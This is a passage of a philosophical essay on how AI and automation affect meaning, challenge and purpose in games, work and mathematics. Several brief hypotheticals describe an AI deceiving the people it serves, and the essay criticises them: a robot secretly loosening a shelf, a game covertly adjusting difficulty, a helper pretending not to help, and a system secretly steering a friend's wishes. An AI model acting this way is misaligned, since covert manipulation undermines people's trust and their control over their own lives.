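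Partial help can remove much of the value in this count. If a machine takes over one intermediate goal and the two below it, the person still does four of the seven tasks. But the total falls from 17 to 9, and their final goal is now worth only 4 because they reached just three other goals on the way. If the machine does everything except the final step, 1 point remains. Hurka calls the numbers artificial, and they shouldn't go into a real reward function, but they help explain why people often want to do a connected piece of work rather than the same number of scattered tasks.

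His other reason is that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. Someone who plays golf for the challenge therefore has a good that a professional who plays only for money lacks, even if they play equally well.

Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play itself, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* (the journal article) argues that both views contain some insight but neither is exactly right. Hurka sees little value in playing an easy game like rock, paper, scissors because it isn't challenging, but on Tasioulas's view it could be worthwhile just as play. If a family asks an AI system to liven up an evening of games, the system shouldn't assume that harder games would be better.

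### Why a learner mistakes the goal for what the player wants

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who play to win from people who try to win for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen calls the second attitude striving play. A striving player adopts a goal only for the length of the game. Nguyen thinks much of the reward is aesthetic, such as the elegance of the player's own moves. *Games Unlike Life* adds that games can teach people new forms of agency that are useful outside the game.

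During a game, a striving player behaves just like someone who wants checkmate more than anything. The player aims every move at it and may groan at each mistake. A system that infers rewards from those moves will conclude that the player wants checkmate and could then supply winning moves or very weak opponents.

Players' choices between games are better evidence. Suppose a player can choose between an opponent they would beat 90 per cent of the time and one who is equally good. If they care only about winning and a win is worth 1 point, the weak opponent is worth 0.9 and the equal one 0.5. If they want a close contest, its value might be 4p(1 − p), where p is their chance of winning. The weak opponent is then worth 0.36 and the equal one 1. Regularly choosing equal opponents therefore suggests striving play, although someone who mainly wants to improve might do the same. A system could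 also observe how the player reacts when an opponent resigns after three moves, since someone who only wanted to win should be pleased.

### Four ways to restore difficulty

People can restore difficulty by agreeing on rules, binding themselves in advance or imposing a limit on everyone. An AI system can also create obstacles without telling anyone.

| Method | Example | Who chooses the limit | What people know | How they get out |
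|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rules | A chess tournament bans computer help | Everyone who enters | The rule and its purpose | They stop playing |
| A commitment | A solver tells an assistant to refuse answers until Friday | The same person, earlier | The rule and its purpose | By an exit they agreed beforehand |
| A limit for everyone | A law bans machine-built houses | Whoever makes the law | The rule, though they may forget its purpose | They change the law or leave |
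| A hidden obstacle | A robot loosens a shelf so that its owner can mend it | The system | Nothing | They can't, because they don't know |

Rules that people choose to accept are the least troublesome way to supply difficulty, because they apply only to those who want to play. A chess player barred from using a computer during a tournament game can still analyse the game with one that evening. Other players rely on the rule, so an assistant should refuse to suggest moves during the game, even if its user begs. But someone doing a crossword alone may drop their own rule whenever they like.

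Commitments help people whose wishes change under strain. Suppose finishing a puzzle alone is worth 8 points to someone and being given the solution is worth 3, but when they are tired at the hardest point, the solution feels worth 9. If they have arranged beforehand that taking it will subtract 2 points, perhaps through a ten-minute wait, it feels worth 7 and they carry on. If they urgently need the solution for something else and it is really worth 20, they can still get it for a net 18. Any penalty between 1 and 12 points would work in both cases, but a lock that nobody can open would also keep the solution from them when they urgently need it.

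A limit on everyone also affects people who never wanted the difficulty. Artificial scarcity, which means restricting the supply of something that could be plentiful, usually has a purpose other than providing difficulty. Copyright restricts copying to give people a reason to create, and Brazil burned coffee in the 1930s to raise its price. A law against machine-built houses would restrict supply to give builders a purpose. If it gave ten builders 8 points each but took 3 points from each of ninety people who just needed somewhere to live, the total gain would be 80 points and the total loss 270. The builders could get most of the benefit without the law by choosing to build by hand.

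A limit that applies to everyone is easier to defend when restraint works only if everyone practises it. The two neighbours who competed over cars would both have gained from a binding agreement, and athletes who would rather not take drugs benefit from a drug ban.

A robot that secretly loosens a shelf so that a retired carpenter can fix it may give the carpenter a happy afternoon. But the carpenter wanted to be useful, and the robot didn't need the help, since it could have left the shelf alone or fixed it in a minute. If the carpenter finds out, every later repair will be suspect, including those the household really needed.

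### Hidden adjustment and who steers the result

Some computer games secretly change their difficulty, for instance by slowing the rival cars when a player falls behind. This keeps races close but also weakens the connection between how well people play and their results.

In the noisy-choice model, a player whose skill exceeds a game's difficulty by 0.41 has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If practice raises the player's skill by 1 point, the chance rises to 80 per cent at the same difficulty. If the game secretly raises its difficulty by 1 point too, the chance stays at 60 per cent and the player can't tell from the results that the practice worked. If the game instead announces that the player has moved up a level, the chance is still 60 per cent, but the player can see the improvement. Golf handicaps are similarly open, because everyone can see the allowance given to weaker players.

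To find out how much secrecy matters, a researcher could randomly assign people to a game with fixed difficulty, one that adjusts openly or one that adjusts secretly. Players would rate their enjoyment and their pride in winning, then rate both again after learning exactly what the game had done. If the secret group loses much of its pride while the open group was proud all along, the problem is secrecy. If pride is low in both groups once they know, players object to the adjustment itself. The researcher should also ask players which version they would choose next, since high enjoyment before the disclosure would only show that the deception had worked.

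Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* considers the same problem for whole lives. A much stronger agent could help so thoroughly that outcomes no longer depended on people's choices, or people could trust its help so much that they stopped trying. The agent might keep people trying by pretending that it won't help and then stepping in when things go wrong. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

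In the post's example, an AI makes sure that someone ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. They seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money themselves. But if they had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given them the full million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives them $1,000,000 whatever they earn.

| Earned by the person | Total if the AI tops up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
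|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but it interferes less, because every dollar the person earns still makes them a dollar richer. With the top-up, work makes no difference until they earn more than a million. Secretly slowing the rival cars has the same effect as the top-up, because the better the player drives, the less help they get.

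Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper could instead give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own purposes. People don't pray for gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it always applies. Courts similarly follow precedent so that people can plan around the law. He offers this as a minimum standard for any other form of help.

One reader objected that an AI that knew everything people would do under its rules would still be determining what happened to them. Another reader suggested a better test, which is how much the outcome would have changed if the person had acted differently. By this test, a helper may foresee the results of a rule as long as the helper doesn't cancel out the effects of what people do. But stable rules can be cruel if they leave people who fail with nothing. The flat gift avoids that too, as would an income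 paid to everyone regardless of earnings.

### Artificial and natural purposes in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a "post-instrumental" world in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In his review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that people would not need to exercise, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study, because machines could write knowledge into their brains. Bostrom thinks a culture of hobbies, conversation and the arts could replace jobs, but he regards the loss of all practical need for effort as a harder problem.

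Part of his answer is artificial purpose, which comes from challenges designed to give people something to do. Someone might climb Everest on foot although a machine could take them to the top at once. People can also give each other purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then has somebody to save from sadness, and the pledger has the satisfaction of providing a purpose. The review calls such solutions "a little gimmicky" and suggests that playing for a team one's community cares about would be more natural.

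Other purposes would remain without anyone inventing them, because they involve wanting a particular person to do something. A robot can't fast on a believer's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her. Friendship seems to create many more such purposes. For example, someone who wants an old friend at their wedding doesn't want a better guest instead.

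Bostrom also argues that other goods could make up for any loss of purpose. Life could be full of beauty and intense pleasure, and the 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as one drunk a century earlier. People could also love and appreciate what is good without having to produce it. Hammerton finds this discussion effective but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against lost meaning. Without that, we can't tell whether they would make up for the loss.

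The Astral Codex Ten review questions whether even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, a weightlifting contest would hold little surprise. And if people could buy new bodies, the richest competitor might simply have the best one. Rules could partly solve this by banning forecasts before the contest or putting similar bodies in the same class, though the review expects endless arguments over what counts as an unfair advantage. A perfect forecast would spoil the suspense, but the lifter would still have to lift the weight, so the objection is more serious for the audience than for a lifter who wants to do something hard.

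### Building houses to some purpose

The strongest objection to a life of games comes from Suits's own book. In the utopia, some people choose to build houses by hand for the challenge. In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the residents then come to think that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves and then others that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and finally they ban the computers. In time everyone believes that carpentry is vitally necessary.

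According to Research Outreach (2020), the philosopher Deborah Vossen sees this as a choice between oblivion and delusion. Either people realise that nothing they do matters, or they preserve their sense of purpose with an illusion of scarcity. Vossen hopes to escape the choice with games that bring people into "the zone", a state of complete absorption that Vossen treats as the goal of life. But if the goal is a state of mind, machines might learn to produce it directly, and the games would be unnecessary again.

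Hurka accepts part of the objection. People in utopia could go through everything a farmer or doctor does now, with the same skill and difficulty, but they would not feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone hungry or stayed ill. Hurka thinks that achieving something good adds to an achievement's own value. He thinks this added value, which a game can't supply, is why we admire Nelson Mandela more than a chess champion.

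But this loss doesn't justify keeping people hungry so that farmers can feed them. Hurka compares it to Moore's observation that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, because there would be no real pain in it. Compassion is good, but nobody would cause pain just so that people could feel compassion. Similarly, a doctor who loves the work can regret that a disease has disappeared without wanting it back.

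Difficulty that people choose can still give them skill, suspense, teammates and a reason to get up early. *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (Yorke, 2018) argues that Suits valued games largely because they bring out human abilities that would otherwise go unused, and that he thought we should start designing such games now. On this view, a society without necessary work would need games to exercise the abilities that work once did, and those games could also exercise abilities that no job ever required. To the worry that we don't know enough about human abilities to design for them, Yorke replies that good games reveal abilities as people play. But rules can't create an ability from nothing. For example, the philosopher Jon Pike points out that people would need wings to take part in a sport of unaided flying.

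The wish to be needed is harder to satisfy. Suits's builders deluded themselves into thinking that computer-made houses were worse and that society depended on their carpentry. They would not have been deluded if a friend, knowing all the facts, had wanted a house they had built. People can value a thing for its history, so the builders would have had a real purpose that no computer could fulfil. But a system can't produce such wishes on demand. If it secretly persuaded the friend to ask for a house, the builders would again be working under an illusion.

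It also matters how much purpose people need from necessary work. Skepticus, the grasshopper's critic in the dialogue, argues that people want neither to play all the time, like the grasshopper, nor to work all the time, like the ant. Someone who looks after a child in the morning and builds for pleasure in the afternoon may not mind that the building is a game. A designer should worry more about people who have nothing left except games, and a harder game is unlikely to solve their problem.

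### Working conditions for a designer

A system should get people's consent before it makes something harder for them, and it should ask when they are rested and know what the easy alternative is. Consent to one difficulty doesn't cover others, so someone who asks for a stronger chess opponent hasn't agreed to have their tax return made harder. Schools can reasonably set exercises for children, because the exercises build skills the children will need, but that reason doesn't apply to making an adult's leisure harder.

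The system should also disclose what it is doing. It can keep secrets the activity depends on, such as the murderer's identity in a mystery or a chess opponent's plan, but the player should know that the opponent is holding back or that the game adjusts to their level. A useful check is whether the activity would still be worth doing if the person knew how the system worked. A level-matched game passes this check. The loosened shelf fails it, so the robot could instead tell the carpenter that the shelf will need fixing soon and ask who should do it.

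People also need a way out, which is hardest to provide when danger is part of what they want. Bostrom briefly proposes areas without the helpful machines, so that a climber who falls there can really die. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the climber is lying in a crevasse, regrets the choice and shouts for help. It suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but leaves open whether people should be allowed to enter without one. A designer should require the safe word. This would remove some of the danger, and a few climbers would value the ascent less. But climbers today accept rescue when they can get it, and their ascents still count. Using the safe word can mean giving up the summit, which is enough to make turning back a real loss.

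No system should manufacture hardship in food, shelter, medicine or safety. People can't freely refuse conditions attached to things they need, so their consent would mean little, and the hardship would also fall on anyone they support. Deliberate scarcity does much less harm when it only affects luxuries. Astral Codex Ten jokes that people in a deep utopia who missed out on a rare digital collectible would have to settle for planet-sized palaces. A gardener who wants to live on what they grow can have poor soil and no machines, as long as they have other food if the crop fails.

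## What to do when the mere existence of an easier way spoils a good

A gardener who chooses to work without machines still knows that a machine could have grown the same vegetables. Someone who gardens for pleasure may not care, just as marathon runners don't mind that cars exist. But someone who has fed a village for thirty years may find the work less worthwhile once the village owns a machine that could do it, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

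### A model of a machine that nobody uses

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models this loss. Workers in the model value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. When a machine that could do the task appears, the product is as useful as before, but each worker makes less difference because more of the work would get done without them.

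Suppose producing something useful is worth 4 points to a worker and making a difference is worth 6. Let q be the quality of the machine as a share of the worker's own. If the second part shrinks in proportion to q, the meaning of the work is

$$4 + 6(1 - q)$$

The work has a value of 10 if no machine can do it, 7 if a machine exists that is half as good as the worker, and 4 if one exists that is just as good. Refusing to use the half-as-good machine doesn't restore the lost value, because the machine could still do half the job if the worker stopped.

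Employers may end up paying for the loss of meaning. Suppose a worker's output is worth 30 to a firm, and the worker could get 30 points of pay and meaning combined in another job. At first a wage of 20 is enough, because the work supplies 10 points of meaning. Once there is a machine that produces output worth 15 and costs 5 to run, the work supplies only 7 points of meaning, so the firm has to pay 23.

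| | Before the machine | Machine exists, firm keeps the worker | Firm rents the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Pay or running cost | 20 | 23 | 5 |
| Developer's fee | 0 | 0 | just under 3 |
| Left for the firm | 10 | 7 | just over 7 |

The firm already made 10 from the original job, so the developer would have had to give the machine away for the firm to use it. The developer can now charge a fee only because the invention removed the job's meaning and so made the job more expensive. If inventing the machine cost 2, the developer makes a profit of nearly 1, but the total falls from 40 to about 38. Before the invention, the firm had 10 and the worker had 30. Afterwards, the firm has about 7, the developer has about 1, and the worker has 30 in another job.

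Most inventions need not work out this way. A machine as good as the worker, with the same costs, would raise the total to 53. The worrying case is a mediocre machine that is chosen mainly because its existence has spoiled the alternative.

Wages often don't adjust fully. Under existing contracts, workers bear the loss up to their rent, the amount by which the job beats their next-best option. A worker who earns 22 but would have accepted 20 has a rent of 2. If the work loses meaning worth 3, the worker absorbs 2 and the firm has to add 1 to the wage.

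Developers also have a reason to automate meaningful work, even though people accept lower pay for it and there is less to save. The meaning a machine removes adds to what its developer can charge, and Gans finds that this can favour automating the more meaningful, lower-paid task. In another version of the abstract, Gans adds that a developer may profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it. Unlike a better machine, publicity alone doesn't improve output and only weakens human work. If so, an exaggerated demonstration also does harm, and an honest account of what the machine can't do would restore some of the meaning.

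### Why a system that serves one user never sees the cost

When a translator's client gets a good translation from an AI assistant, the client is pleased, but the translator feels less needed. The translator isn't part of the conversation and may never use the assistant, so a system that learns from its users' choices and ratings has no evidence of this loss. Refusing the client wouldn't prevent it, because the translator already knows what the assistant can do. Only the people who decide what to build and how to announce it could have prevented the loss, and they aren't affected when it falls on translators at firms that never adopt the assistant.

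An ordinary randomised trial would miss this loss. Suppose the existence of an AI translation assistant has lowered the meaning of every translator's work from 10 to 7, and a researcher then gives the assistant to half of them. Both groups start at 7, so comparing them would not reveal the drop. The researcher would have to vary what people know instead, as Card and colleagues did when they told random employees about a website listing everyone's pay. The researcher could measure the effect directly by showing a random half of a workforce a machine that can do their task, then asking everyone what pay they would need to stay.

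The existing evidence is less direct. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a survey of technology employees in which the perceived risk of being replaced by AI led to defensive overwork and burnout, most strongly among those who found their work most meaningful. But these employees feared losing their jobs, which is different from keeping a job that matters less.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find their jobs with how easily machines could do them. In data from 2013, the most automatable jobs were the less meaningful ones, but this was no longer true in data from 2023. Automatability scores are a poor guide to which tasks people have lost, because they measure what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. In Gans's model, however, machines' ability to do a task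 is enough to cause harm.

### The achievement gap

People who do work alongside machines can lose something else. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge an achievement by four conditions:

1. how valuable the output is;
2. whether the person caused it, and not by luck;
3. how much effort, time or other commitment it took;
4. whether the person acted voluntarily.

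They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three, and call the result an achievement gap. When an algorithm plans a warehouse worker's route, the worker no longer has to think about it. People who maintain machines are like a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but do not perform it. Supervisors keep more of the creative work, but even AlphaGo's designers did not choose its moves.

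The argument is weaker for maintenance than for following orders, since repairing a complicated robot can take more skill than tightening the same bolt all day. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, also finds the warehouse an odd example, because picking items off shelves was never a great achievement. Scripter argues that these workers lose autonomy rather than achievement.

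Scripter mainly objects that the claim is ambiguous. On a weak reading, automation creates some achievement gaps, which is plausible but might not matter if new achievements appear elsewhere. The strong reading is that automation removes more chances for achievement in work overall than it creates, and Scripter thinks nobody has shown this. Scripter seems right, and philosophy alone can't settle the question because the answer depends on which jobs appear.

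If the machine stays in its shed, none of the four conditions changes. The village gardener's vegetables are as nourishing as before and take as much work to grow. So a person can suffer either Gans's loss or the achievement gap without the other.

### Too easy, too good or too late

In *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, Dietz (2023) calls what the gardener has lost a contribution, an achievement that leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been. In one of Dietz's stories, the gods tell Sisyphus that his boulder will finally stay on the summit and become part of a temple. But they have also brought in Heracles, who could easily push it up, so the temple no longer depends on Sisyphus even if he pushes the boulder himself.

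Contributions could become impossible in two other ways. The world may already be too good to need them, as when Sisyphus looks for weeds in a garden that has none. Or a person may come too late, if there are only a limited number of fundamental laws to discover or good stories to tell. Dietz admits that this last possibility is the most speculative.

Dietz thinks it would be futile to send Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake, because the temple gets built either way. He concludes that we should judge contributions by the difference that everyone's actions make together. If a kind goddess dismissed Heracles to help Sisyphus, their combined actions would achieve no more than before. This view explains why it seems pointless to hide a cure so that someone can rediscover it. But it applies only to the value of contributing, and Sisyphus might still gain strength or enjoy the climb.

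Being replaceable by another person is different from being replaceable by Heracles, because the other person has to give up something. If a nurse resigns, the hospital hires another, who has to leave another ward. Heracles gives up nothing by pushing the boulder, so Sisyphus doesn't even save him any effort. This difference is the best answer to the objection that most workers are already replaceable by other people and that few nurses conclude from this that their work makes no difference.

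It therefore matters whether machines would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports the economist Pascual Restrepo's argument that live performance, hospitality and other socially intensive work may stay human because the computing power needed to replace it would be more valuable in other uses, such as mastering fusion energy. In that case, a person who does the work still makes a difference, because it frees a machine for something else. The loss is greatest where a machine can do the work and costs almost nothing to use.

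### Options that tempt

An unused option can also do harm by tempting people. In a post on harmful options, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a side corridor that bypasses every enemy, leads to the goal and contains all the rewards the player would have earned on the way. A player who never takes the corridor would still notice it during every fight, and would probably enjoy the game less. He also imagines a devil who ruins someone's life just by offering wishes that the person always refuses.

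The post draws on research suggesting that more options can make people less satisfied, because people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains and every option they pass up feels like a loss. Later studies have often failed to find this effect, so we can't assume that every extra option hurts. The corridor is a more convincing example of an option that hurts, because it offers what the player is already working for.

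The player and the gardener need different remedies. Walling up the corridor solves the player's problem completely, and an assistant can do something similar by hiding its "solve this for me" button when a user asks it to. Hiding the machine in the shed doesn't help the gardener, who knows that the village no longer depends on the garden. An assistant can also learn about temptation from its own user, which it can't do for the loss that Gans describes.

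### Chess and Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, by four games to one. He retired in November 2019, saying that he was no longer at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm open with his story, but their four conditions don't explain his retirement well. His victories over other people took as much skill and commitment as ever, but he had lost his place at the top. A player who loved Go for other reasons might not have felt that loss. He also played professionally for more than three years after the match, so the defeat may not have been his only reason to stop.

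Other players adapted. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, people played significantly better and more often tried moves that nobody had played before. Some of the improvement may come from studying the programs' moves, and the study didn't measure whether players enjoyed the game as much. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people stop striving once a machine is better.

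Chess players have had longer to adjust, and the game has clearly not declined since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025. These figures overstate how many people play, since many sign up and never return. The pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy also brought in many of the members.

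We can't infer much about the village gardener from these cases, because nobody ever needed chess moves the way people need vegetables. A chess player's win makes a difference only within a contest that excludes machines, so a stronger program outside the contest doesn't change who wins. In Gans's terms, a machine reduces the value of making a difference only if it could step in and do the job, and the rules of chess contests prevent that. Games can therefore keep their value when machines play better, but no such rules stop a machine from growing vegetables or developing vaccines.

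### Mathematics

Mathematicians compete to be first and enjoy the search, much as chess players enjoy the game, but other people also use their results. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

A student who is now thinking of leaving mathematics may expect universities to hire fewer mathematicians, or may no longer see the point of proving theorems. More research posts would help only in the first case.

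The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, expects mechanisation to change what people think mathematics is. Lederman takes him to suggest that mathematicians might come to care less about getting answers and more about human understanding, the artistry of proof and the special certainty that proof gives. A machine that proves a theorem can't understand it for you, so the value of understanding it yourself, like that of finishing a marathon, survives even if a machine got there first.

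Being first can't be preserved in the same way, because nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone has already seen. But Lederman doubts that being first matters much in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved all those people. The example is persuasive about being first, but it doesn't address Gans's or Dietz's point. The aliens never offered anyone penicillin, so Fleming made as much difference as we thought. If they had been ready to supply it, his work would have mattered much less.

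### Grief for a world that may be better

Lederman accepts that a world without necessary work would lose something valuable, but argues that it could still be much better than ours. He compares this loss to the dying of local dialects in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. It is reasonable to grieve for them, but the young don't wish that more people had to stay and speak them, and the old don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

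Lederman expects to grieve when human work is no longer needed, but doesn't conclude that the need for it should continue. Lederman argues that most work is worse than philosophers imagine, and that love, friendship and art could more than make up for what disappears. Lederman also asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

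The pessimist thinks the loss outweighs the gains. One reader of Lederman's essay replied that most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. The reader also rejected his comparison with high-jumpers, who didn't give up when people invented aeroplanes. The reader argued that spectators want to see a human jump, but people mostly want a finished theorem or painting and don't care how somebody made it. The reader thought even chess had suffered, because computers have made the world championship more technical and less interesting.

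Lederman answered that academics are often worse than other people at finding value outside work, because they love their jobs. That is fair, but it doesn't show that people who lose their work will find value elsewhere. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) argues that some won't. People often point to family, hobbies and civic life as plentiful sources of meaning, but Scripter replies that meaning depends on a person's history and social world, so some of these sources may be out of reach for a particular person. For example, taking up the violin wouldn't replace thirty years of shipbuilding for a shipbuilder of fifty-five.

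Scripter is writing about the transition, when many people have lost their work and others still have theirs, while Lederman is optimistic mainly about those who grow up afterwards. Both could be right. Lederman doubts that people raised to take pride in their work could adapt, and finds little personal consolation in the prospect of a better world. The pessimist must also claim that later generations would be worse off, and the young people of Val Camonica are some evidence against that. This evidence isn't decisive, because people may not miss a good they never knew, even if their lives are poorer without it.

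### What a society can do

| Response | Example | What it can save | What patients might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep some fields for people | Only people may enter a tournament | The contest and its skills | Nothing in chess, lives in medicine |
| Keep separate records | A journal marks proofs that people found unaided | Being first among people | Nothing |
| Delay | A developer waits five years before release | Time to finish a project or retrain | Five years of treatment |
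| Compensate | Developers pay for the meaning they remove | Income and some of the loss | Little, unless the charge stops a useful machine |
| Accept the loss | Employers improve other parts of the job | Friendship at work, new skills | Nothing |

Medicine is the hardest case because a machine that can catch every diagnosis a doctor misses makes the doctor matter less by making the patient safer. Nobody should remove the machine to make the doctor indispensable again. Reserving a field for people is therefore easiest to defend where nobody else needs the result, as in sport and some pure mathematics.

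Keeping separate records for humans and machines hardly affects people who need results, because the machine's results stay available. Lee Sedol could still have led a human-only ranking, though he might not have wanted it. Mathematicians could also use such records to see who was the first person to find a proof. But the records can't make a human proof needed when a machine has already supplied one, and they depend on honest reports of who did what.

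If a disease kills 1,000 people a year, a two-year delay in using a machine that would cure it means 2,000 deaths, and no plausible gain in researchers' sense of purpose would justify that. When the result is a theorem with no known use, a developer could withhold a machine's proof for a few years while people look for their own. But their search would matter less than before, because everyone would know that a proof already existed. The developer would also have to release the proof as soon as someone needed the theorem.

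Compensating people preserves the benefits of the easier way, but money is an imperfect substitute for meaning. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that a third of workers valued their jobs for purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society, and another 17 per cent for recognition and prestige. SmarterArticles reports that the survey covered 8,234 adults in four countries, and that one in five workers would refuse to leave their job for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. The offer was hypothetical, and some workers may have doubted the guarantee. It also involved leaving a job, whereas the workers Gans considers may keep their jobs but value them less.

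Charging developers for lost meaning would at least discourage inventions that remove more meaning than they earn in profit. In the earlier example, the half-as-good machine removes 3 points of meaning and earns its developer a profit of about 1, so a charge of 3 would stop it. The machine as good as the worker removes 6 points, but its developer could make about 19 and would still build it. Like the fee on status races, such a charge could tempt people to exaggerate their losses. Disputes over the amount should not delay a medical machine.

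People who accept the loss can still try to offset it. Danaher and Nyholm suggest giving workers more autonomy, better training and a stronger sense of community, though they concede that this may mean little if the job consists of stapling paper. It would probably work better for nurses, whose patients want company as well as treatment.
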